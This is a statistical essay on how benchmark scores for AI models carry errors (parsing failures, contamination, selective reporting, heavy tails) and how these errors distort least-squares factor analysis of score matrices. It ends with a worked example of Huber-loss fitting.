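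Two results with the same name can measure different quantities. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on one standard text when its total loss is divided by the number of tokens, and 8.79 when the same loss is divided by the number of words. Mixing the two versions in one column of scores would add errors unrelated to the models' ability or to chance.

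Hardy and colleagues estimate that differences between contributors account for about 9% of the variance that affects model rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard, more than differences in architecture do. This 9% includes more than error, because contributors also train their models differently, and some of those differences may be real improvements.

### Errors that push scores up or down

Failed answer extraction lowers a true score of $p$ to $p(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of correct answers that the parser misses, so strong models lose the most points. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM and compared the results with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official records for a Pythia model contained empty answers, which counted as zero, while the answers in the new run earned a low but non-zero score. The error was small because the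 model was weak, but the same fault would remove most of a strong model's score. As Ho and colleagues point out, random guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options, so a zero on a long test of this kind is almost certainly a technical fault.

Contamination, where a model sees test questions during training, raises scores. If a model with true score $p$ has seen a fraction $c$ of the questions and answers all of those correctly, its score rises by $c(1-p)$. Seeing 10% of the questions adds 6 points to a true score of 40% but only half a point to a true score of 95%. The errors may also be correlated across models. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, so contamination in a base model could raise the scores of all the models derived from it.

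Selective reporting also makes published scores too high. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite it and score inflation as reasons why standard benchmarks have lost authority. The effect is larger on noisier tests. If developers publish a result only when it is better than expected, and the errors are normally distributed, published scores are too high by 0.8 standard deviations on average. That is about 1.2 points when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and about 7 points on a 30-question test at a score of 50%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' own scores may be optimistic, but when sources disagree, their table uses the score from a release post rather than one from a leaderboard.

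Keeping the best of several results raises scores too. The best of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.7 points if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. DeepSWE-preview's best run out of ten scored 37.0%, compared with a mean of 34.4%. Counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeds raises the same model's score much more, from 34.4% to 52.9%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the highest score across reasoning settings. This is reasonable if capability means what a model can do under good conditions, but it favours models tested in many settings.

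How large an error can be also depends on the true score. A model with a true score of 97% can score up to 97 points too low but only 3 points too high, and for a model with a true score of 5% it is nearly the reverse. Large errors will therefore be mostly downward for strong models on easy tests and mostly upward on hard tests. This asymmetry can bias a Huber fit as well as a least-squares fit.

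### Heavy tails in prediction errors

The most direct evidence of heavy tails comes from the prediction errors of BenchPress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarise these errors by medians because the tails are heavy, and their prediction intervals give an idea of how heavy. They give wider intervals to predictions they estimate to be riskier, then choose a multiplier so that the intervals cover a given share of the hidden scores. The intervals are 19.6 points wide for 80% coverage, 27.0 for 90% and 35.4 for 95%.

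The 95% interval is therefore 1.81 times as wide as the 80% interval. The ratio would be 1.53 for normal errors, 1.81 for Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and 1.86 for the Laplace distribution. The last two both fit reasonably well, although the t distribution has an infinite fourth moment and the Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, has finite moments of every order. The intervals show that large misses are more common than under a normal distribution, but they contain little information about the most extreme 5%.

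However, an error in a prediction is not the same as an error in a score. On the scale of the factor model, the difference between a hidden score and its prediction is

$$y_{it} - \hat y_{it} = e_{it} + \left(l_i^\top f_t - \hat l_i^\top \hat f_t\right).$$

The idiosyncratic error $e_{it}$ is part of the hidden score. The term in brackets is the error in the estimated common component, which can be large even if the hidden score is perfectly accurate.

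Another experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos shows that this second term matters. They hid the same ten scores on each of 23 benchmarks and varied how many of the benchmark's other scores the method could use. Going from 5 to 20 visible scores lowered the median error from 5.8 to 4.7 points and narrowed the 80% interval from 32.3 to 23.0 points. The hidden scores did not change, so the improvement must come from better estimates of the common component. Prediction errors were also about 40 times larger for the hardest models to predict than for the easiest, and pooling errors of such different sizes can itself produce heavy tails.

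Noise between runs seems to explain only a small part of the prediction errors. If the errors are normal, a median error of 4.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs would account for only about 5% of that variance. The rest could come from different test settings, special skills or errors in the fit. The heavy tails of the prediction errors are therefore only indirect evidence of heavy tails in the scores.

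### Bounded scores and the logit scale

Percentage scores are bounded, so results about infinite moments do not strictly apply to them, and "heavy-tailed" can only mean that a few errors are far larger than the typical one. Such errors are possible on long tests, where the typical error might be 1.5 points. If a model that should score 60% is wrongly given a score of zero, the error is then 40 standard deviations. The bounds are more restrictive on short tests. With 30 questions and a true score of 50%, the standard error is 9.1 points, so no error can exceed 5.5 standard errors.

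The logit scale, which BenchPress uses, changes the picture because it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The slope of $\log(p/(1-p))$ is $1/(p(1-p))$. Multiplying the standard error of the raw score by this slope gives the approximate standard error of the logit:

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

| Questions | True score | Standard error, points | Standard error, logits |
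| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 97% | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 50% | 9.1 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 97% | 3.1 | 1.07 |

The raw errors in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of only 1.4, but on the logit scale they differ by a factor of 12. The approximation is also inaccurate near 0% and 100%. A model with a true score of 97% answers all 30 questions correctly about 40% of the time, and the logit of 100% is infinite. If BenchPress changes such a score to 99.9%, the logit is 6.9 instead of the true 3.5, an error of 3.4.

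Pooling errors of such unequal size produces heavy tails even if each error is normal. A standard measure is kurtosis, the fourth moment of the errors divided by the square of their variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ varies between scores, the kurtosis of the pooled errors is

$$3\,\frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma^4]}{\left(\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]\right)^2}.$$

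If 90% of scores come from tests like the one in the top row of the table and 10% from tests like the one in the bottom row, the pooled errors have a kurtosis of 3.2 in raw points and about 27 in logits. On the logit scale, 3.3% of the errors lie more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution.

Standardising each benchmark evens out some of the differences in error size between tests, but not those between models on the same test. On a 30-question test, the logit of a model at 97% still has about three times the error of a model at 50%. One could correct for this by weighting each logit by $np(1-p)$, the inverse of its sampling variance. A robust loss is more useful for errors whose size cannot be calculated in advance, such as those from a failed parser. The Epoch fit keeps scores as fractions, so it avoids the logit's stretching of errors.

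### Large residuals that reflect real skill

In the one-factor fit by Ho and colleagues, some large residuals seem to reflect specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. Differences in test setup could also contribute, because the external scores in their data do not all use the same scaffold.

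Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it ran PCA on the data behind its index. The first component captures about half the variance and has positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second has higher weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, than on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all OpenAI models. The component is only slightly larger than random data would produce, so the evidence for it is modest, but the result fits the view that Anthropic concentrates on agentic coding.

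Specialisation of this kind should recur across related benchmarks and related models, whereas a broken parser or a typing mistake often affects a single score. A robust loss gives less weight to any score with a large enough residual, whatever the cause. In a one-factor fit, it could therefore reduce the influence of the scores that would reveal a second factor.

Specialisation and differences in setup may cause larger errors than random noise. The root-mean-square residual in the fit by Ho and colleagues is 9.9 points, several times the sampling error of a 500-question test. Adding factors may not remove all of this non-random error, since Hardy and colleagues tried six factor structures on individual questions and found non-random residuals with every one.

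### Work that assumes light tails

Some recent work on score matrices assumes that very large errors are rare. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation*, derive guaranteed prediction intervals for a model's performance on unseen tasks. They model the score matrix as a low-rank table plus sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose tails shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Up to constants, the condition is

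$$P(|e| > x) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \quad \text{for all } x > 0.$$

Bounded errors always satisfy this condition for some $\sigma$, so the assumption holds for percentage scores. But rare large errors require a large $\sigma$. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 points satisfy the condition with $\sigma = 2$. If 1% of the errors are 50 points, $\sigma$ must be at least 15. The width of the intervals is proportional to $\sigma$, so they would become more than seven times as wide.

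Karuturi and colleagues tested their method on 157 models and 86 tasks, and the coverage of their 95% intervals was within 0.8 percentage points of the target. This is encouraging for the intervals but weak evidence about the tails of the error distribution. Coverage measures how often scores fall outside their intervals, not how far outside, so a few scores that are wrong by 50 points could be among the 5% expected to fall outside.

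Zhu and colleagues rank 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely they are used to evaluate capable models. To limit the influence of outliers, they measure the spread of scores from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They test the ranking's sensitivity to noise by adding only Gaussian errors, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.2. Under moderate noise, rank correlations stay above 0.9. Gaussian noise changes every score by a broadly similar amount, so the test does not show what would happen if a few scores fell to zero and the rest stayed the same.

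### Checking the tails of a score matrix

An analyst can check for heavy tails by fitting the factors and examining the residuals $\hat e_{it} = y_{it} - \hat l_i^\top \hat f_t$. With $m$ residuals $\hat e_1, \dots, \hat e_m$ and mean $\bar e$, the sample kurtosis is

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(\hat e_j - \bar e)^4}{\left(\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(\hat e_j - \bar e)^2\right)^2}.$$

For independent normal errors, the sample kurtosis is close to 3, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/m}$ in large samples, where $m$ is the number of residuals. The standard error is 0.5 for 96 residuals, so a kurtosis of 6 would be strong evidence against normality.

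Sample kurtosis is unreliable in small tables because it cannot exceed $m^2/(m-1) - 3$. For one model's residuals on 12 benchmarks, the maximum is 10.1, however wrong a score may be. In larger tables, one extreme residual can account for almost all of the kurtosis, so a high value can come from either a generally heavy-tailed distribution or a single mistake.

A quantile plot makes this distinction easier to see:

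1. Sort the residuals from smallest to largest.
2. Plot the $k$-th residual against the value that cuts off a share $(k-\tfrac{1}{2})/m$ of a normal distribution.
3. Draw a straight line through the middle half of the points, so that the extremes do not affect it.

On a normal Q-Q plot, normal residuals stay close to the line. With heavy tails, the points curve below it on the left and above it on the right. A single wrong score appears as one isolated point, and a curve at only one end suggests that large errors mostly go in one direction. For 1,152 residuals, the size of the complete part of the Artificial Analysis table, the largest should be about 3.3 standard deviations if the errors are normal and about 7.8 if they follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

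A weakness of both methods is that residuals differ from the original errors. Least squares moves the fit towards an outlier, which shrinks the outlier's residual and enlarges others. With 12 benchmarks and three factors, just estimating a model's factor scores absorbs, on average, a quarter of any error in one of its benchmark scores. Predicting each benchmark score from a fit that excludes it avoids this, but the residual then also includes the error in predicting the common component.

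It also helps to plot each benchmark separately, or to divide each residual by its expected sampling error before pooling. Otherwise, the mixture of short and long tests may make the residuals look heavy-tailed. Separate plots contain few points, though. If 1% of scores are badly wrong, a benchmark with 96 models has a 38% chance of having no badly wrong scores, and one with 20 models has an 82% chance.

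## When large errors break least-squares factor estimates

A single wrong score can make a least-squares fit produce a factor that does not exist. Suppose five models have factor scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and four benchmarks all have a loading of 1. Without ordinary errors, each model's score on every benchmark should equal its factor score, but the best model's score on the fourth benchmark is recorded as −3 instead of 2.

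| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **−3** |

PCA needs only the sums of squares and products of the columns. The first three columns each have a sum of squares of 10, and so does the product of any two of them. The fourth has a sum of squares of 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9 = 15, and its product with any other column is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 − 6 = 0:

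$$Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & 10 & 0\\ 10 & 10 & 10 & 0\\ 10 & 10 & 10 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The non-zero eigenvalues are 30 and 15. For the clean table, every entry of this matrix would be 10, and the only non-zero eigenvalue would be 40. The wrong score reduces the first factor's loading on the fourth benchmark to zero and creates a false second factor, which loads only on that benchmark and accounts for a third of the total variation. A model with both factors reproduces the table exactly, including the wrong score, so the residual in that cell is zero.

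Keeping only one factor does not recover the true common components either. The one-factor PCA fit predicts 0 for every model on the fourth benchmark, and its squared residuals add up to 15. The true common components leave a single error of 5, which is 25 when squared, so least squares selects the wrong fit. The absolute residuals add up to 7 for the PCA fit and only 5 for the true components, which is why a Huber fit can do better on this table.

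The first factor still ranks the models correctly because it depends on the three benchmarks without large errors. A plain average over all four benchmarks would put the top two models in the wrong order, giving the best model 0.75 and the second-best model 1. Re-centring the fourth column changes little, since its inner product with each of the other columns remains zero. The eigenvalues become 30 and 10.

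The damage also depends on which model has the wrong score. Suppose the same error of −5 instead changes the middle model's score from 0 to −5. The eigenvalues are now 50 and 15, and the first factor has twice the loading on the fourth benchmark that it has on each of the others. With these weights, the middle model's scores add up to 2 × (−5) = −10 and the weakest model's to −2 − 2 − 2 − 4 = −10, so an average model ties for last place.

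### Comparing the factor with the errors

Whether PCA finds the true factor depends mostly on the largest singular values of the common component and the error matrix $E$. A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest length it can give a unit vector, and for $E$ its square is the largest eigenvalue of $E^\top E$. With a single factor, the common component's largest singular value is $\sqrt{NT}$ times the root-mean-square of its entries. In the clean 5 × 4 table, this is $\sqrt{20}\times\sqrt{2}$, or about 6.3. The error matrix has one non-zero entry, of size 5, so its largest singular value is 5, which is not much smaller.

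Larger tables give the factor more of an advantage. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest singular value of the error matrix is about $\sigma(\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{N})$. For the complete part of Zhu's table, which has 96 models and 12 benchmarks, this is $13.3\sigma$, while the factor's singular value is 33.9 times the root-mean-square common component.

Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, in *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, worked out what one large entry does to a table of otherwise ordinary independent errors. Let $S$ be the size of that entry in error standard deviations. As long as $S$ is below $(NT)^{1/4}$, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix does not move. Above that threshold it becomes, in units of the error variance,

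$$\lambda_{\max} = \left(\frac{N}{T}+\frac{S^2}{T}\right)\left(1+\frac{T}{S^2}\right).$$

In a 96 × 12 table, the threshold is 5.8 standard deviations. An error of 10 standard deviations raises the largest eigenvalue from 1.83 to 2.29, even though the table contains no factor. Biroli and colleagues give a financial example with 500 return series of 1,000 observations each. With tails typical of intraday returns, the largest eigenvalue is about 8, compared with 2.9 for normal errors.

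A real factor has to pass the same threshold. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, add a low-rank signal to a matrix of noise. With normal noise, the signal becomes visible only if its singular value exceeds $(NT)^{1/4}$ error standard deviations. Below that, the estimated direction is unrelated to the true one in the limit. The threshold is the same for one wrong score because a matrix with a single non-zero entry has rank one, as does the common component of a single factor. We therefore can't distinguish one wrong score from a modest real factor using the eigenvalues alone. The eigenvectors can help, because the false factor is concentrated on one model and one benchmark, and larger errors make it more concentrated.

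How often errors pass the threshold depends on the tails of their distribution. Suppose that the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks like $x^{-\alpha}$, so that moments of order below $\alpha$ are finite. The largest of $NT$ independent errors is then of order $(NT)^{1/\alpha}$, which outgrows $(NT)^{1/4}$ exactly when $\alpha$ is below 4. *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché, 2007) proved that in this case, if the table's two dimensions grow in proportion, the top eigenvalues of a pure error matrix follow the squares of its largest entries.

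| Tail index of independent errors | Largest singular value of the errors | Consequence for PCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α above 4 | of order √N + √T | No false factors in the limit |
| α between 2 and 4 | of order (NT)^(1/α), below √(NT) | Strong factors survive, and large single errors look like weak factors |
| α below 2 | of order (NT)^(1/α), above √(NT) | The errors swamp even strong factors |

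Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom belongs in the middle row. If the errors in a 96 × 12 table followed this distribution, about two of the 1,152 errors would exceed 5.8 standard deviations.

### What finite variance protects

The middle row is easy to misread as a failure of PCA. Standard theory assumes finite fourth moments, but a strong factor, one that affects a fixed share of all benchmarks, does not need them if the errors are independent and come from one distribution. The reason is a theorem that Seginer proved in 2000, as restated in *Norms of structured random matrices* (2021). For independent mean-zero errors with the same distribution, the expected largest singular value is of the same order as the expected length of the longest row plus that of the longest column. Finite variance is enough to keep these lengths small compared with $\sqrt{NT}$:

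1. Pick a cap $K$ and split the squared errors into those below $K$ and those above.
2. In any one row, the squared errors below the cap add up to at most $NK$. Divided by $NT$, this is $K/T$, which vanishes as the number of models grows.
3. The squared errors above the cap, added over the whole table and divided by $NT$, approach their average. If the variance is finite, a high enough cap makes this average as small as one likes.
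4. The squared length of the longest row is therefore negligible next to $NT$. The same argument works for columns.

So the errors' largest singular value grows more slowly than the factor's, and least squares recovers the space of a strong factor in the limit. A simpler bound is too loose to show this. It says that the largest singular value is at most the square root of the sum of all squared errors, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{NT}$, the same order as the signal. This bound alone therefore does not rule out PCA failing, however large the table is.

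Sharper perturbation bounds can also overstate the effect of a large error. The survey by Fan and colleagues bounds the error in the estimated directions by a constant times the noise's largest singular value divided by the gap between the signal's singular values. In a 96 × 12 table where one factor explains 81% of the variance, the signal's singular value is 30.5. If one cell contains an error of 10 benchmark standard deviations, a bound of this type with a constant of one allows the loadings to turn by 19 degrees. The true change is at most 4 degrees if the affected model lies within one standard deviation of the average and the ordinary errors are ignored. The bound is larger because it covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, whereas this error affects the loadings through only one of the 96 models. Standardising the affected benchmark again afterwards distorts its own loading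 more, as the earlier example of a broken answer parser showed, but has little effect on the others.

The affected model's factor score is less well protected. With loadings near 1, an error of 10 in one of 12 benchmarks shifts the score by 10/12, or 0.83, almost a full standard deviation of the factor. Only adding benchmarks, not models, reduces this shift. In the consistency argument, both numbers grow.

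This protection disappears when the variance is infinite. Qiu, Li and Yao (2023), in *Robust estimation for number of factors in high dimensional factor modeling*, simulated tables with three true factors. The three factors stood out among the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix when the data were normal, but not when they came from a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance or even a mean. Of the four matrices compared on the Cauchy data, only the one built from ranks showed all three factors clearly. *Heavy-Tailed Principal Component Analysis* (2026) instead replaces the squared loss with a logarithmic one, which remains well defined even when the moments do not exist.

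Bounded percentage scores cannot fall in the bottom row of the table, and moment conditions do not describe every kind of bad score. *Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series* (Dijk and Cho, 2026) treats heavy tails and outliers as related but distinct problems. A bad score caused by a failed parser seems closer to an outlier, because the failure replaces the real score instead of adding an unusually large error from the usual distribution.

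### Weak factors and wrong counts

A strong general factor is much larger than the errors, but later factors often aren't. Suppose a factor affects only some benchmarks, so that its squared loadings sum to order $N^{\gamma}$ instead of $N$. A strong factor has $\gamma=1$, while a skill that matters for a fixed number of benchmarks, even as others are added to the table, has $\gamma=0$. *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings* (2021) shows that PCA is consistent for any $\gamma$ above 0, although it converges more slowly as $\gamma$ falls. At $\gamma=0$ it is inconsistent, a result that goes back to Alexei Onatski. *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors* (2024) adds that if the errors are independent across both rows and columns, the estimated factor scores are also asymptotically normal for every $\gamma$ above 0.

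Heavy tails probably raise this threshold. In a square table with $N=T$, the weak factor has a singular value of order $N^{(1+\gamma)/2}$, and the largest single error is of order $N^{2/\alpha}$. The singular value grows faster than the largest error only if $\gamma > 4/\alpha-1$. With a tail index of $\alpha=3$, this means $\gamma > 1/3$, so in a table of 1,000 benchmarks a factor would need to affect more than about ten. This argument compares growth rates and ignores constants, and it is not a published theorem.

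Even a factor above the threshold can be poorly estimated. In a 96 × 12 table with normal errors, a second factor that explains 8% of the variance left by the first has a singular value of 10 error standard deviations. By the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, its estimated loadings would correlate at 0.89 with the true ones, but its estimated factor scores at only 0.67. One benchmark score that is wrong by 10 standard deviations produces a singular value of the same size. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that in a finite table the chance of losing the true direction grows with the noise, without a sharp threshold.

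Rules for counting factors are more fragile than the estimate of the first factor, because most of them rely on a gap in the eigenvalues, which a false factor can create or move. *Robust Factor Number Specification for Large-dimensional Elliptical Factor Model* (2018) found that a popular rule based on the ratio of neighbouring eigenvalues gradually loses power as the tails get heavier. Rules that take their cutoff from random-matrix theory have the same weakness, according to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026).

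Standardising the benchmarks limits how much one wrong score can change the estimated number of factors, because a standardised column has a variance of 1 however wrong one of its entries is. If the other benchmarks share a single factor and correlate equally, one wrong score cannot push the second eigenvalue of the correlation matrix above 1. The 5 × 4 table reaches this limit exactly, with eigenvalues of 3 and 1 after standardisation. A rule that keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1 would narrowly reject the false factor. Two wrong scores for the same model can exceed this limit. In the earlier example with 60 models, two false zeros raised the second eigenvalue to 1.6.

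### Errors that hit a whole row

Large errors do more harm when they occur together for one model than when they are scattered over the table. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Spurious Factor Dilemma*, study data from the multivariate t distribution and its relatives, where each row has its own random scale. The largest scale in the sample produces its own eigenvalue, roughly proportional to the square of that scale. A finite fourth moment prevents this when errors are independent, but not when they share a row's scale.

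In one example, 500 observations of 500 variables follow a multivariate t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has a finite fourth moment. The two true factors have sample eigenvalues of 51.1 and 26.6. Noise alone produces a third eigenvalue of 19.7, and standard rules give three factors. If each of the 250,000 errors had its own scale, the largest would typically be well below the threshold of 22 standard deviations for a single cell. In nearly half of repeated simulations of this design, one standard rule gave too many factors.

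The formula of Biroli and colleagues suggests that if the errors in one model's row are independent and normal but $\xi$ times as large as the other models' errors, they produce a separate eigenvalue once $\xi^2$ exceeds about $1+\sqrt{T/N}$. With $T=96$ models and $N=12$ benchmarks, $\xi$ needs to be about 2. That model's errors would then typically be around two ordinary standard deviations, and none of them would have to look like an outlier.

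Whether a false factor appears also depends on the direction of the errors. If a fault lowers all of a model's scores by similar amounts, the errors follow the same pattern as the general factor's loadings, so the model seems less capable than it is but no false factor appears. A false factor appears only when the errors are mixed, such as when a scaffold raises scores on coding tests and lowers them on the rest.

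Hu and colleagues found what looks like a real case in the stock market crash of October 1987. They used daily returns on 49 industry portfolios over the 64 trading days of that quarter. The first three eigenvalues were 404, 19.2 and 10.5, and two of three rules for counting factors chose three. 20 October alone contributed 71.4% of the variance of the second component but only 0.3% of the first. Their correction reduced the count to one. Since they picked this episode after exploring the data, it illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

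Their correction multiplies each squared observation by a random number with mean one and recomputes the eigenvalues, 200 times by default. A real factor draws on many observations, so the random numbers average out and its eigenvalue barely moves. An eigenvalue that depends on one observation moves with that observation's multiplier. To a first approximation, the result depends only on each row's share of the component's variance:

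$$z_{tk} = \frac{(v_k^\top y_t)^2}{\sum_{s}(v_k^\top y_s)^2}, \qquad R_k \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{tk}^2,$$

where $v_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvector. $R_k$ is near 0 for a factor spread over many rows and near 1 for one that rests on a single row, and Hu and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.4. For the crash data, the second component scored between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about the square of 71.4%. The first scored 0.20 to 0.21 and passed. By the same approximation, though, some single day must account for at least a fifth of even the market factor.

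### Four checks on a score matrix

These results suggest some checks to run before trusting a least-squares fit. The theory describes large tables without gaps, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI scores, so applying the results to benchmarks is an inference. The values below come from the thresholds for a single error, a real factor and a noisy row.

| Study | Models × benchmarks | Single error that can look like a factor | Smallest visible factor, share of variance not due to other factors | Error scale at which one model can look like a factor |
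| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | 5.3 standard deviations | 3.5% | 1.4 times the usual |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | 7.2 | 1.9% | 1.5 times |
| Zhu (complete rows) | 96 × 12 | 5.8 | 2.9% | 2.0 times |
| Kearns | 4,395 × 19 | 17 | 0.3% | 4.0 times |

**Number of benchmarks.** An error of $S$ standard deviations in one of a model's $N$ benchmark scores shifts its score on a general factor by roughly $S/N$, however many models the table has. For factor scores accurate to 0.2, errors must stay below about 2.4 standard deviations with 12 benchmarks and 20 with 100.

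A factor's strength can be judged by comparing its eigenvalue with the largest one that normal errors would produce, which is $(1+\sqrt{N/T})^2$ times the error variance. The first eigenvalue in Zhu's data, 9.53, is far above any such limit. The second, 0.91, is also above the limit if it comes from the 96 complete rows, for which the limit is about 0.3. A single wrong score could produce a second eigenvalue of that size only if it were off by about eight of the benchmark's standard deviations, which someone would probably notice. A single model could produce one with errors of about 2.4 standard deviations on each of the 12 benchmarks, in a pattern that the general factor does not absorb.

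The **largest residual** can be compared with the single-error column after dividing it by a measure of spread that the outlier cannot inflate, such as the median absolute residual divided by 0.67. As before, a fit that leaves out the suspect score is safer. In the 5 × 4 table, the one-factor fit includes that score and leaves a residual of −3 where the true error is −5, and a residual of −2 on a correct score for the weakest model.

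**Clustering by model.** This check computes $R_k$ for every factor. For a normally distributed factor and 96 models, $R_k$ should be about 3/96, or 0.03. In the data of Maimon and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro contributes almost half the variance of one factor, which would give that factor an $R_k$ a little over 0.2. The factor would pass the cutoff of 0.4, even though it rests on far fewer models than a sample of 60 suggests. The check can also miss a false factor when the same fault affects several models. If it affects three equally, each contributes a third of the false factor's variance, so $R_k$ is 0.33 and the factor passes. Very small tables are also hard to judge. In the 5 × 4 example, $R_k$ is 0.44 for the false factor and 0.34 for the true one.

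## Fitting factors to one score matrix with the Huber loss

The Huber loss limits the influence of any single residual on a fit. Peter Huber proposed it in 1964 for estimating an average from contaminated data. Two methods used by He and colleagues apply it to factor models. Iterative Huber regression applies the loss to every cell of the table, while Huber PCA applies it to each model's whole row of residuals. On the 5 × 4 table with one wrong score, both recover most of the loading that least squares reduced to zero, but only iterative Huber regression also protects the factor score of the affected model.

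### The loss and its weights

For a residual $u$ and a threshold $\tau$, the loss is

$$H_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12u^2 & \text{if } |u|\le\tau,\\[2pt] \tau|u|-\tfrac12\tau^2 & \text{if } |u|>\tau.\end{cases}$$

Some authors use twice this amount, which has the same minimiser. The derivative measures how hard a residual pulls on the fit. It equals $u$ up to the threshold and stays at $\tau$ or $-\tau$ beyond it. Dividing the derivative by the residual gives a weight:

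$$w(u)=\frac{H_\tau'(u)}{u}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{|u|}\right).$$

The table below uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Residual | Half the squared residual | Absolute loss | Huber loss | Huber pull | Huber weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.375 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Under squared loss, a residual of 5 has about 17 times as much influence on the fit as a residual of 0.3. Under absolute loss, all residuals have equal influence, regardless of size. The Huber loss behaves like squared loss for ordinary errors and like absolute loss for large ones. A very large threshold $\tau$ gives least squares, and a $\tau$ close to zero gives absolute loss up to a constant factor.

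The best model in the 5 × 4 table has the scores 2, 2, 2 and −3, where the last should also be 2. Their mean is 0.75 and their median is 2. Each correct score pulls the Huber average $m$ up by $2-m$, and the wrong score's downward pull is capped at $\tau=0.5$, so $3(2-m)=0.5$ and $m=1.83$. The median does better here because the three correct scores agree exactly. With normal errors, however, the variance of a median is about 57% larger than that of a mean in large samples, while the variance of a Huber average with a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations is only about 5% larger.

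Software usually computes Huber fits by repeated weighted least squares:

1. Fit by ordinary least squares and compute the residuals.
2. Give each observation the weight $\min(1,\tau/|u|)$.
3. Refit by weighted least squares, and return to step 2 until the coefficients settle.

This works because the Huber loss is a concave function of the squared residual, so it never rises above its tangent at the current residual $u_0$:

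$$H_\tau(u)\le H_\tau(u_0)+\tfrac12\,w(u_0)\,(u^2-u_0^2).$$

Weighted least squares minimises the sum of the right-hand sides. Both sides are equal at the current fit, so a refit cannot increase the total Huber loss.

### Iterative Huber regression

The cellwise method replaces the sum of squares in PCA with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H_\tau\!\left(y_{it}-l_i^\top f_t\right).$$

He and colleagues minimise it by alternation, as BenchPress does with squared loss:

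1. Run PCA to get starting factor scores.
2. For each benchmark, run a Huber regression of its $T$ scores on the factor scores. The coefficients are the new loadings.
3. For each model, run a Huber regression of its $N$ scores on the loadings. The coefficients are the new factor scores.
4. Rescale and rotate $L$ and $F$ to meet the normalisation, which leaves the common component unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the common component $FL^\top$ barely changes.

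In the 5 × 4 table, the scores on the fourth benchmark are −2, −1, 0, 1 and −3. When the first three loadings are scaled to 1, PCA gives a loading of 0 for the fourth benchmark and factor scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

For the Huber regression, let $l$ be the new loading. The four correct scores leave residuals of $-2(1-l)$, $-(1-l)$, 0 and $1-l$, which stay below the threshold of 0.5 near the solution. The wrong score leaves $-3-2l$, far beyond it. Each residual's pull on the loading is its derivative times the model's factor score, and at the minimum these pulls cancel:

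$$(4+1+0+1)(1-l)=0.5\times 2,\qquad l=\tfrac56\approx0.83.$$

The first three benchmarks fit exactly and keep loadings of 1. In the next step, the affected model's factor score solves $3(2-f)=0.5\times0.83$, so $f=1.86$. Repeating both steps until the estimates converge changes the loading only from 0.83 to 0.82 and leaves the factor score at 1.86.

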